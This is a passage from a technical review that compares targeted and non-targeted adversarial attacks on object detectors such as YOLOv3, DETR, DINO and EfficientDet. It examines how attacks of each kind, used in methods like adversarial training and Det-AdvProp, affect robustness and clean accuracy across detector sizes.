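| Faster R-CNN | 67.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
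| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, on COCO | 54.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |

Here fabrication did slightly more damage than the non-targeted attack on all six detectors, and vanishing did more on four. The reason the two teams got such different results is unclear. Their clean scores for YOLOv3 also differ (78.7 and 83.4), so they can't have tested under identical conditions.

Most of the attacked scores in the second table are so close to zero that the rankings depend on fractions of a point. A weaker attack would separate the objectives better. With the budget of 1 that Chen and colleagues mostly use for training, more detections would probably survive, and the rankings could change.

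The table also shows that the type of detector can affect which attack works best. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage ones. Of the five VOC detectors, the two-stage Faster R-CNN did keep the most mAP under the non-targeted attack, but the least under the vanishing attack.

Both teams found that targeting the least-likely class does more damage than targeting the most-likely one, even though the least-likely class is harder to reach. Chow and colleagues' counts help explain this. Fewer than 80% of objects took on the assigned least-likely class, but nearly all took on some wrong class, which is enough to lower mAP.

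More recent results on transformer detectors, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image, favour vanishing attacks. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues) introduced AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), a form of PGD that also learns where in the image to strengthen or weaken the perturbation. They ran ten steps with a perturbation budget of about 8 against 12 detectors on COCO. The non-targeted version reduced mAP to between 3.8 and 25.6. The vanishing version reduced it to between 0.9 and 5.1 and did more damage on 11 of the 12 detectors.

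Part of the reason may be how much weight each objective gives to each object. Under ordinary cross-entropy, if a real object has a sigmoid score of $p$, the gradient that lowers its logit has size $1-p$ in the non-targeted attack and $p$ in the vanishing attack. As the score falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the non-targeted gradient grows from 0.05 to 0.95, so most of it comes from objects that the detector already misses. The vanishing gradient shrinks from 0.95 to 0.05, which leaves more of the perturbation budget for objects that the detector still finds.

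This also shows why the inequality above applies to loss and not mAP. Lowering an object's score from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles its loss from 4.6 to 9.2, but doesn't change the output if the detector discards every box below 0.05. So even a non-targeted attack that exactly maximizes the loss could lower mAP less than a targeted attack does.

### Trying many targets

In research on image classifiers, targeted attacks usually outperform non-targeted ones, which seems to contradict the YOLOv3 results from Winter and colleagues. The difference is that the attacker in this research tries many targets. They can aim at each wrong class in turn and keep any attempt that fools the classifier.

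Croce and Hein compared the two approaches on classifiers designed to resist attack. The non-targeted attack ran from five random starting points, and the targeted attack tried the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On three datasets of natural images, the targeted attack reduced accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was typically two or three percentage points and at most 12.5. On handwritten digits, the non-targeted attack was stronger against six of the nine classifiers. Croce and Hein included the targeted attack in AutoAttack, their set of four attacks for testing defences.

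The targeted search's advantage could come partly from extra computation, since it had nine attempts per image and the non-targeted attack had only five. A result in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) suggests that computation is not the main reason. On the paper's most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, non-targeted PGD left 61.1% accuracy, and a search that targeted every wrong class left 56.3%. Both used 20 random starts of 200 steps each, but the search repeated them for every wrong class, for a total of about 36,000 steps per image. Non-targeted PGD with 1,000 starts of 100 steps each, or 100,000 steps in total, was slightly weaker than the non-targeted version with 20 starts.

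They also mapped the loss around four images on which only the search had succeeded. In much of the area within the budget, the gradient led PGD away from the successful perturbation. The toy example has the same problem: most of the range leads to cat, and only a targeted attack reliably reaches fox.

The toy example also suggests why a search works well. Its logits are linear, so the gap between fox and dog is linear too, and a single targeted step finds the largest lead fox can have within the budget. Repeating this for every wrong class and keeping the best result finds the largest lead of any wrong class. Real networks are only roughly linear over small distances, so the search is not guaranteed to find the largest lead, but it does try directions that the gradient at the original image would not point to.

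How much targeting helps depends on the model. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein's non-targeted attack on the cross-entropy loss left 44.8% accuracy and their targeted search left 44.3%, so Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about the strength of PGD was nearly right for that model. The gap was much larger for some other defences.

These results are compatible with the YOLOv3 figures, because TOG's mislabelling attacks choose one false class for each object in advance and never try another. If an attack can succeed with only one of nine wrong classes, a random choice picks that class one time in nine, while a search over all nine always includes it. A search over targets is therefore usually stronger than a single random target. A single well-chosen target can still work well, as "background" did for AFOG.

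A full search is much harder for a detector. An image with five objects and 79 wrong classes for each has about 3 billion possible sets of false labels, not counting those for the background anchors. A more practical version would try a few sets and keep the one that most increases the loss on the correct labels. Even so, trying ten sets for ten steps each would take as many gradient computations as a 100-step non-targeted attack.

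### Attacks on detectors of different sizes

In their main benchmark, Winter and colleagues tested detectors that vary widely in size. The targeted attack was EBAD (Ensemble-based Black-box Attacks on Dense Prediction), which changes the predicted classes of objects. It combines gradients from several known detectors, called surrogates, and adjusts the weight of each one according to the loss of a victim detector. The non-targeted attack was OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion), which distorts a detector's internal features by weakening the most significant ones and amplifying those around them.

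The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost on adversarial images made with YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues trained all the detectors on COCO, tested them on VOC images and counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Lost to EBAD (targeted) | Lost to OSFD (non-targeted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 74.5% | 91.3% |
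| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 72.5% | 90.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 53.9% | 89.5% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 39.0% | 92.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1% | 85.5% |
| YOLOX-l | CSPNet | 87.5 | 12.1% | 84.3% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5% | 27.3% |

DINO with Swin-L, a large transformer detector with about 217 million parameters, resisted both attacks best. YOLOX-l resisted the targeted attack but not the non-targeted one. The detectors differ in several ways besides size, so this comparison doesn't establish that larger detectors are safer, either in general or against targeted attacks in particular.

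One factor is whether the attack had access to the detector. EBAD used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so the 72.5% loss for Faster R-CNN comes from a partly direct attack. DETR and FCOS are better examples of transfer, where an attack made on one detector is tried on another. They have the same type of backbone as Faster R-CNN but lost much less to EBAD.

The damage also depends on the source detector. DINO lost 27.3% of its mAP to OSFD images made with YOLOv3, 15.4% to images made with Faster R-CNN, and 40.2% to images made with Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller Swin transformer. DINO's size did not change, so the variation must come from the source. When Yahn and colleagues attacked a DINO detector with a Swin-L backbone directly, the non-targeted version of AFOG removed 87% of its mAP and the vanishing version removed 96%. DINO's resistance in the table is therefore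 mostly resistance to transferred attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also found that transferred attacks did less damage to newer detectors.

The two attacks also distort the image by different amounts. EBAD could change each pixel value by up to 30, while OSFD's largest change was 7. However, a large change to a few pixels can be less visible than a small change to many, so Winter and colleagues also measured LPIPS, a score based on a neural network's features that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. A higher score means more visible distortion. OSFD images made with YOLOv3 scored 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD when its pixel changes were limited to 10. The pixel limits alone therefore don't show which attack was allowed to distort the image more.

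EBAD and OSFD differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of whether an attack is targeted. The TOG results on the second YOLOv3 are a better guide because both attacks use the same basic method. The non-targeted attack removed 22% of that detector's mAP, and the targeted least-likely-class attack removed 8%. Targeted effects seem not to transfer reliably between detectors. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a TOG attack made SSD300 label both a person and a bicycle in a photograph as buses. Given the same altered image, SSD512 detected false objects instead.

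Input resolution can also distort these comparisons, since larger detectors in a family often take larger images. Chow and colleagues made non-targeted TOG images for Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 2.6. Enlarging the images to 800 by 800 left them almost as damaging, with an mAP of 3.9, but shrinking them to 300 by 300 brought the mAP back up to 50.2. Shrinking removes fine detail from the perturbation, so a small detector could look robust in a transfer test just because its input is smaller.

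Winter and colleagues found that resizing also weakens AFOG. DETR scored 13.2 mAP on AFOG images at the size used in the attack, and 66.6 after they resized the images to their original dimensions. AFOG's results therefore apply to an attacker who controls the exact pixels that enter the network.

### Sizes within one family

Testing detectors from a single family removes some of these differences. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Phuc, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack on YOLOv8 models of several sizes. The attack raises the detector's loss by changing pixels only inside the predicted boxes, and can stop once the detector finds no objects or the image reaches a set level of distortion. Attacking larger models took more steps and more distortion. This suggests that larger YOLOv8 models are harder to attack, but the experiment used only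 a non-targeted attack, so it can't show whether detector size affects which kind of attack is stronger.

Image-specific attacks left the pairs of related detectors in the *TOG* experiments with almost no mAP, so the weaker universal vanishing attack shows the differences between them more clearly. Chow and colleagues found that SSD300 kept 41% of its clean mAP under this attack and SSD512 kept 58%. The two share a backbone and differ mainly in input resolution. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, SSD512 should be the less resistant of the two, because it has almost three times as many input values for the attacker to change. The two YOLOv3 detectors have the same input resolution but different backbones, and the one with the heavier Darknet-53 kept 17% of its clean mAP, compared with 28% for the one with the lighter MobileNet. Resistance was greater at higher resolution but lower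 with a heavier backbone, so "size" had no single effect even in this small comparison.

The AFOG experiments cover a much wider range of sizes and test several objectives on each detector. The table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector in two families kept. The DINO detectors share a framework but have different backbones.

| Detector | Parameters | Non-targeted | Vanishing | Fabrication |
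| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 40 million | 10% | 11% | 23% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 76 million | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 48 million | 11% | 3% | 13% |
| DINO, ViTDet | 108 million | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217 million | 13% | 4% | 15% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 219 million | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 229 million | 12% | 4% | 9% |
| DINO, InternImage | 241 million | 13% | 5% | 9% |
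| DINO, EVA | 1,037 million | 20% | 7% | 14% |

The two DETR detectors come closest to isolating the effect of size, because they differ mainly in backbone depth. The larger one kept slightly more mAP under all three attacks. The non-targeted attack did the most damage to the smaller DETR, by 0.4 mAP, and the vanishing attack did the most to the larger one, by 0.1 mAP. These margins are too small to attribute to size.

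Among the DINO detectors, the largest kept the most mAP under the non-targeted and vanishing attacks, but the smaller ones showed no steady trend with size. Four detectors with 217 to 241 million parameters kept 7% to 13% of their mAP under the non-targeted attack, so the type of backbone matters at least as much as moderate differences in size. The vanishing attack did the most damage to all seven detectors, which range from 48 million to more than a billion parameters.

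Fabrication is the only attack whose rank appears to change with detector size. AFOG's version takes the detector's low-confidence guesses, marks them as certain and pushes the output towards them, which makes it targeted in form. Yahn and colleagues tested it on 12 detectors. It did more damage than the non-targeted attack on six of the seven with over 100 million parameters, but on only one of the five smaller ones. But the smaller detectors come from four designs, while six of the seven larger ones use DINO, so the difference could just as easily be due to design as to size.

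## How are targeted and non-targeted attacks used to train a detector?

The best attack to train on depends on the trainer's goal, and isn't necessarily the one that does the most damage to a finished detector. Some trainers want a detector that resists attacks, and may accept lower accuracy on ordinary photographs to get it. Others want higher accuracy on ordinary photographs, and use the altered images as extra training data, like flipped or cropped copies.

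For both targeted and non-targeted attacks, the detector trains on the altered image with the correct labels. If a targeted attack uses the false label "cat" for a dog, that label is used only to compute the perturbation, and the detector still learns to classify the object as a dog.

### Two losses that pull in different directions

Zhang and Wang used only non-targeted attacks to train detectors to resist attackers. They first had to decide which loss to attack, because the two parts of the detection loss require conflicting changes to the image.

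To show this, they computed the gradients of the classification loss and the localization loss for the same image, then plotted one against the other for each pixel value. The points did not fall along the diagonal line that matching gradients would produce. The two gradients covered different ranges of values, and their directions were inconsistent.

They also attacked a single image many times from random starting points, sometimes raising the classification loss and sometimes the localization loss. On a two-dimensional map, the two groups of adversarial images partly overlapped, but each also covered areas the other did not. The overlap fits their finding that an attack on either loss harms both classification and localization.

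A small example shows what happens when an attacker adds the two losses together. Suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient of the classification loss is (2, −1, 4) and the gradient of the localization loss is (−1, 3, 6). The losses agree about the third value and disagree about the first two. If both losses are linear, one FGSM step of size 1 has these effects:

| Loss attacked | Step | Classification loss | Localization loss | Sum |
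| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | (+1, −1, +1) | +7 | +2 | +9 |
| Localization | (−1, +1, +1) | +1 | +10 | +11 |
| Sum of both | (+1, +1, +1) | +5 | +8 | +13 |

Attacking the sum raises each loss by less than a dedicated attack would (5 instead of 7, and 8 instead of 10). Zhang and Wang were concerned about this interference, and Chen and colleagues say it is why attacking the sum produces weak adversarial examples.

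Examples made by attacking the summed loss are weaker against each branch taken separately, but not in total loss. The total rises most when the attacker targets the sum. This is always true with linear losses, because an FGSM step increases the loss it attacks by as much as the budget allows.

The same is true of the training objective that Zhang and Wang propose:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{x' \in S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}} L_{det}(\theta, x', y, b)$$

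Here $b$ is the set of correct boxes, $S_{cls}$ is the set of images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and $S_{loc}$ is the set that maximise the localization loss. Conventional adversarial training maximises the total loss over every image within the budget, while the new method searches only $S_{cls}$ and $S_{loc}$. A maximum over a smaller set can't be higher, so if both maxima were computed exactly, the new method would train on images whose total loss was no higher than in conventional training. Its advantage would have to come from attacking one branch at a time without interference from the other.

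In practice, the trainer picks a random starting point within the budget for each training image and takes one FGSM step to raise the classification loss, then takes a separate step from the same starting point to raise the localization loss. The trainer keeps whichever of the two altered images has the higher total loss and updates the detector on it, so the detector never trains on clean images.

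### What resistance costs

Zhang and Wang tested this on SSD with a VGG16 backbone, an older convolutional network. They trained it from scratch on about 16,000 VOC images and tested it on 4,952 others, with a budget of 8 in both training and testing. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Attack used in training | Clean | Attack on classification loss | Attack on localization loss | DAG | RAP |
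| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localization loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| The stronger of the two separate attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Attacking the classification and localization losses separately and choosing between them beat attacking their sum in every test, by more than 9 mAP on clean images. However, training on the localization loss alone preserved more accuracy on clean images, and training on the classification loss alone was marginally better against attacks on the localization loss.

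In the two single-loss rows, each detector surprisingly resisted the attacks it was not trained on better than the detector that was trained on them. Against attacks on the classification loss, the detector trained on localization attacks scored 23.7 and the one trained on classification attacks scored 21.8. Against localization attacks, the detector trained on classification attacks scored 32.2 and the one trained on localization attacks scored 26.5. Much of what these detectors learned must therefore carry over from one loss to the other, presumably through the backbone that both branches share.

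Training on non-targeted examples can evidently give some protection against an attack with a targeted loss. DAG pushes regions towards specific wrong classes, and none of these detectors was trained on such an attack, but the DAG column shows that the full method raised mAP from 0.3 to 28.5.

The adversarially trained detectors stayed fairly stable as the attacker took more PGD steps, while the standard detector fell towards zero within a few steps. Even when the attacker could make only small changes to the image (a budget of 2), a 20-step attack cut the standard detector's mAP from about 72 to about 4.

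Adversarial training reduced clean mAP by a third, from 72.1 to 48.0. On COCO, the same SSD design's clean score fell 12 points, from 39.8 to 27.8, while its score under RAP rose from 2.8 to 16.5. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the adversarially trained detector scored just 18.0 on clean images and 16.4 under attack. The trained detectors still had difficulty with small objects and objects that look like another class.

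A trainer who expects attackers might accept this exchange. For one who wants better results on ordinary photographs, it defeats the purpose.

### Keeping clean and adversarial statistics apart

Xie and colleagues looked for the cause of this loss in image classifiers. They trained EfficientNets, the classifiers used as backbones in EfficientDet, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized model, reached 81.7% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training, but 78.2% when trained only on PGD images with a budget of 4.

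They then trained the network on adversarial images for 175 epochs (passes through the training set) and on clean images for the rest. This recovered 3.3 points, leaving the network only 0.2 points below ordinary training. Most of the damage was therefore reversible, which fitted their view that it was caused by mismatched statistics and not by the adversarial images themselves. But they thought finishing on clean images might overwrite some of what the network had learned from the adversarial ones.

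Their alternative, AdvProp (short for Adversarial Propagation), uses both kinds of image throughout training. The objective adds the clean loss to the adversarial loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

As written, the attack in this objective is non-targeted because it raises the loss on the correct label. AdvProp differs from earlier training on such mixtures in its use of an auxiliary batch norm.

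Suppose one internal feature averages 10 on clean images and 14 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. After normalisation, the clean images centre on −0.7 and the adversarial ones on +0.7, and the spread within each group is 0.7 instead of 1. The later layers therefore receive two groups of inputs, neither centred on 0. If each group has its own batch norm, both centre on 0 with a spread of 1.

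AdvProp therefore starts each training step by attacking the network with the auxiliary batch norm switched in, which produces an adversarial copy of every image in the batch. The clean images then go through the network with the main batch norm, and the adversarial copies go through with the auxiliary one. AdvProp adds the two losses and updates the shared parameters once. After training, the auxiliary batch norm is no longer needed, so the finished network is the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

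The two sets of statistics end up different. Xie and colleagues tested a trained EfficientNet-B3 on clean images with each batch norm, keeping all the other layers the same. It scored 81.8% with the main batch norm and 78.6% with the auxiliary one.

Separating the statistics also changed the result of training. On ResNet-50, another common classifier, conventional adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. The exact form of the attack mattered much less. EfficientNet-B5 reached 83.7% without adversarial images and 84.3% with each of three attacks: ordinary PGD, PGD without the random start, and a version with no limit on the perturbation. The comparison didn't include a targeted attack, so it doesn't show whether one would do as well.

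### From classifiers to detectors

Detectors usually start from a pretrained classifier, so pretraining the backbone with AdvProp and then training the detector normally would be the least computationally demanding way to use AdvProp. Chen and colleagues tried this first. The AdvProp version of EfficientNet-B5 was 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary version, and also better on corrupted images. But the advantage largely disappeared after up to 300 epochs of detector training on COCO. Detectors with AdvProp backbones did about as well as those with ordinary ones, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted images.

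They therefore moved the adversarial images into the detector's own training. Their method, Det-AdvProp, combines the auxiliary batch norm with the selection rule of Zhang and Wang. In its non-targeted form, each step works like this:

1. With the auxiliary batch norm switched in, make two altered copies of each image, one for each loss:

$$\hat{x}_{cls} = \Pi\left(x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{cls}(\theta, x, y)\right)\right)$$

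$$\hat{x}_{loc} = \Pi\left(x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{loc}(\theta, x, b)\right)\right)$$

2. Keep whichever copy has the higher total loss on the correct labels:

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x' \in \{\hat{x}_{cls},\, \hat{x}_{loc}\}}{\arg\max} \; L_{det}(\theta, x', y, b)$$

3. Compute the detection loss of the clean image with the main batch norm, and of the chosen copy with the auxiliary one.
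4. Add these two losses and update the parameters to reduce the sum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E} \left[ L_{det}(\theta, x, y, b) + L_{det}(\theta, \hat{x}, y, b) \right]$$

Chen and colleagues call the second step a max-max rule because it takes the larger of two losses that the attacks have already tried to maximise. Which copy it selects depends on $w$, the weight of the localization loss in the detection loss. Suppose the first copy has a classification loss of 0.9 and a localization loss of 0.3, and the second has 0.6 and 0.5. With $w = 1$, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the rule selects the first copy. With $w = 2$, they are 1.5 and 1.6, so it selects the second. A designer who changes $w$ to balance ordinary training therefore also changes how often the detector trains on each attack. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the rule selected each copy.

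The trainer repeats the attack at every step using the detector's current gradient, so the altered images change as the detector learns. A perturbation that exploited a weakness in the first epoch may be useless by the hundredth. Most other forms of augmentation don't adapt to the detector in this way. AutoAugment, for example, used an automatic search with RetinaNet and part of COCO to find a policy of operations such as rotation, and that policy stays fixed during training.

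The auxiliary batch norm also limits how much robustness to attacks Det-AdvProp can guarantee. During training, the attacks and the adversarial images both use the auxiliary batch norm, but the deployed detector has only the main one. It therefore differs slightly from the network trained against the attacks. It may still resist some attacks, since the two share all their other layers, but the design gives priority to clean images.

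### Is it the attack, or just more training?

Making and testing the altered copies takes time. Chen and colleagues estimate that Det-AdvProp needs about three times as much computation as ordinary training, so a fair comparison has to give ordinary training the same allowance. They did this by training for 900 epochs instead of 300. They also ran the adversarial training method of Zhang and Wang on EfficientDet with a budget of 1. For D3, the results were:

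| Training of EfficientDet-D3 | mAP on COCO | mAP on COCO-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 300 epochs | 46.8 | 28.8 |
| Ordinary, 900 epochs | 47.0 | 28.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 29.6 |
| RandAugment (a simpler policy of random changes) | 47.0 | 29.7 |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp, non-targeted, budget 1 | 47.6 | 30.8 |

Longer training accounts for at most a quarter of the gain on clean images and none of the gain on corrupted ones. The comparison with adversarial training is more informative because both methods choose between the same two attacks and use the same budget. Adversarial training lowered mAP on clean images by 1.5, while the other method raised it by 0.8.

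Det-AdvProp differs in that it keeps the clean images in training and gives the adversarial images their own batch norm. Chen and colleagues don't test these two changes separately on detectors. The ResNet-50 results from Xie and colleagues suggest that the separate batch norm matters, but those networks were classifiers.

Even adversarial training improved D3's score on corrupted images, by 1.1 mAP. The budget probably explains why D3's score on clean images fell much less than SSD's, which fell 24 points on VOC, although the detectors, datasets and scoring rules also differ.

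Chen and colleagues also trained D3 to detect one class at a time, as a face or pedestrian detector does. Det-AdvProp helped most when training images were scarce. It raised mAP from 25.4 to 28.7 for donuts, which had 1,585 training images, but only from 58.2 to 58.5 for people, which had 66,808. AutoAugment lowered mAP for all three classes tested.

### Does it matter which loss the attack uses?

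The full method is fairly elaborate, so Chen and colleagues compared it with simpler versions on their three largest detectors. All of these comparisons used non-targeted attacks with a budget of 1. The version with three batch norms skips the selection step, keeping both altered copies and giving each kind its own auxiliary batch norm.

| What the attack uses | D3, COCO | D4, COCO | D5, COCO | D3, COCO-C |
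| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 46.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 28.8 |
| Localization loss only | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 30.0 |
| Classification loss only | 47.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 | 30.5 |
| Summed loss | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 30.4 |
| Both losses, three batch norms | 46.7 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 30.6 |
| Full Det-AdvProp | 47.6 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 30.8 |

The full method performed best on all three detectors, but its lead over the classification-only version shrank from 0.4 on D3 to 0.2 on D4 and 0.1 on D5. Each result is a single figure with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest leads may be due to chance.

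The middling results of the summed loss are weak evidence that the two gradients conflict, although Chen and colleagues take them as confirmation. Attacking the sum did about as well as attacking either loss alone, with differences of 0.1 mAP or less on clean images. In the VOC experiment, by contrast, using the summed loss instead of the classification loss alone lowered the result by 8 mAP. The conflict may matter less when the budget is 1 instead of 8, or when half the training loss comes from clean images. The full method improves on the summed loss by 0.5 mAP on D3, which is larger than any sign of conflict in the single-loss rows.

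The two single-loss versions differ more clearly on corrupted images, where attacking classes beat attacking boxes by 0.5 mAP on D3. Chen and colleagues suggest that corruption such as noise or snow may mainly hurt a detector's classification branch.

The version with three batch norms is the only one that didn't improve clean accuracy on any detector. The paper's explanation is that two sets of adversarial images regularise the detector too strongly. Regularisation is anything in training that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, but too much of it keeps the network from fitting the data well enough. This version has two adversarial losses for every clean one, so clean images make up a third of the training signal instead of half.

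That imbalance may be a likelier cause than the extra batch norm. Xie and colleagues also tried a third batch norm in their classifiers, to separate images altered by AutoAugment from unaltered ones, and it raised the accuracy of their smallest network from 77.6% to 77.9%. Reducing the weight of the two adversarial losses in the detector would help test this, but Chen and colleagues don't report trying it.

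### What changes in the targeted version

To make the attack targeted, the trainer replaces the correct classes in the first step with random classes and uses targeted FGSM to lower the classification loss on the random classes.

Chen and colleagues considered two ways to assign the random classes. The first gives a random label to every anchor, including those on empty background. The second does so only for anchors that cover an object. They expected the choice to matter because earlier work on augmentation had found that treating objects and background differently helped.

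Training with false labels on only the object anchors gave almost the same results as ordinary training, even at a budget of 5. All the targeted results therefore come from the version that relabels every anchor.

They offer two tentative reasons. First, an image that makes the detector mistake background for an object may contain features that are useful to learn from. Second, far fewer anchors lie on objects than on background. D3 has about 150,000 anchors if there are nine at each position. If there are about a thousand background anchors for every object anchor, only about 150 lie on objects.

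The focal loss makes the imbalance more extreme. Easy background anchors barely affect a non-targeted attack, but they dominate a targeted attack that gives them false labels. The targeted version of Det-AdvProp is therefore mostly a fabrication attack, which pushes the detector to report objects of random classes all over the image.

The small number of object anchors can't fully explain why relabelling them did nothing. FGSM changes each pixel value by a full step however weak its gradient, so a loss with fewer anchors doesn't necessarily give a smaller perturbation. The localization loss also covers only anchors on objects, and attacking it alone with a budget of 1 raised D3's clean mAP by 0.3 and its COCO-C score by 1.2. A perturbation based only on object anchors can therefore be useful in training. Something about pulling those anchors towards random classes seems to have made the perturbation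 useless, though Chen and colleagues don't specify which detectors the relabelling test used.

The paper doesn't report a run that relabels only the background anchors, which would show whether the false objects are what helps. It does vary the budget between object pixels and background pixels, but this limits where the image changes, not which labels the attack uses. A larger budget on the objects slightly improved results on COCO-C and made little difference on COCO.

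Chen and colleagues also don't explain what happens to the localization loss in the targeted attack. They state that the non-targeted attack raises the loss of both branches, but for the targeted attack they describe false classes and no false boxes. They announced a release of trained models, but readers can't tell from a model's weights which losses the attack used.

The targeted attack may use only the classification loss, which would leave one altered copy per image and nothing to select. The trainer might instead choose between that copy and one made by an ordinary non-targeted attack on the boxes. Or the trainer could pick random boxes as well and pull the predictions towards them.

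The first possibility would complicate any comparison of the two attacks, because the non-targeted version would use a loss that the targeted version didn't. On clean images, the targeted version scored the same as the non-targeted attack on the classification loss alone for D3 (47.2 mAP) and D4 (49.6), and 0.2 lower for D5. If the targeted attack did leave the boxes alone, the non-targeted attack's whole advantage on clean images for D3 and D4 could come from the localization loss. On corrupted images, the classification-only attack still beat the targeted one on all three detectors, by 0.4 to 1.2 mAP, and the localization loss can't explain that difference.

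## Which attack suited which size of detector?

Chen and colleagues compared the targeted and non-targeted versions of Det-AdvProp in 2021, using EfficientDet-D0 to D5. They trained the detectors on COCO for 300 epochs. Both versions used one-step FGSM with a budget of 1. The only other changes to the training images were horizontal flips and random rescaling. The targeted version pulled every anchor towards a random class, while the non-targeted version raised the losses on the correct classes and boxes.

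### Clean images

These are the mAP scores on the 5,000 ordinary COCO validation images:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Targeted | Non-targeted | Non-targeted minus targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.0 | −0.7 |
| D1 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 40.1 | −0.4 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.4 | −0.4 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.6 | +0.4 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | +0.2 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.8 | +0.3 |

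Targeted training worked better for D0, D1 and D2, while non-targeted training worked better for D3, D4 and D5.

Almost all of this change with detector size comes from non-targeted training. Targeted training raised mAP by 0.2 to 0.4 at every size, and D3 gained as much from it as D0, so it would be misleading to call it a method for small detectors. Non-targeted training lowered mAP by 0.3 for D0 and by 0.1 for D1 and D2, but raised it by 0.8 for D3 and by 0.5 for D4 and D5, which was more than those three gained from targeted training.

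The better choice also changes more abruptly than detector size does. D2 has about twice as many parameters as D0, but the gap between the targeted and non-targeted versions changes by only 0.3 mAP. D3 has 50% more parameters than D2, and the gap changes by 0.8 mAP. D5 has almost three times as many parameters as D3, but its gap is slightly smaller. If extra capacity gradually shifted the balance towards non-targeted examples, D5 should favour them more than D3 does. Either something particular happens between D2 and D3, or chance has made a gradual change look like a step. D3's non-targeted score is the most suspicious figure because it is the largest gain in the table.

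### Corrupted images

On COCO-C, the order does not flip at D3:

| Detector | COCO-C mAP, ordinary | COCO-C mAP, targeted | COCO-C mAP, non-targeted | rPC, ordinary | rPC, targeted | rPC, non-targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 62.4% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| D1 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 26.1 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| D2 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
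| D3 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 | 61.5% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| D4 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.9% |
| D5 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 33.7 | 61.2% | 62.9% | 65.1% |

Both versions of the attack helped every detector. D0 did marginally better with targeted examples, but the larger detectors did better with non-targeted ones, by 0.5 mAP at D1, 0.4 at D2, 0.7 at D3, 1.0 at D4 and 1.3 at D5. Chen and colleagues call the improvement from the non-targeted version much larger, which is fair for D4 and D5 but overstates the difference at D1 and D2.

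The non-targeted attack's lead on corrupted images grows fairly steadily with detector size, so the corrupted scores are better evidence of a size effect than the clean ones. Larger detectors have more to recover, since with ordinary training, corruption lowers D1's score by 15.8 mAP and D5's by 19.9. This doesn't fully explain the trend, because the lead also grows as a share of that loss, from about 3% at D1 to about 6.5% at D5.

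Non-targeted training gives a higher rPC, the share of clean mAP that survives corruption, at all six sizes. At D0, though, it wins only because its clean mAP is lower. With the targeted version's clean mAP of 34.7, its 22.1 on COCO-C would give an rPC of 63.7%, just below the targeted version's 64.0%. Non-targeted training stays ahead at D1 and D2 after the same adjustment.

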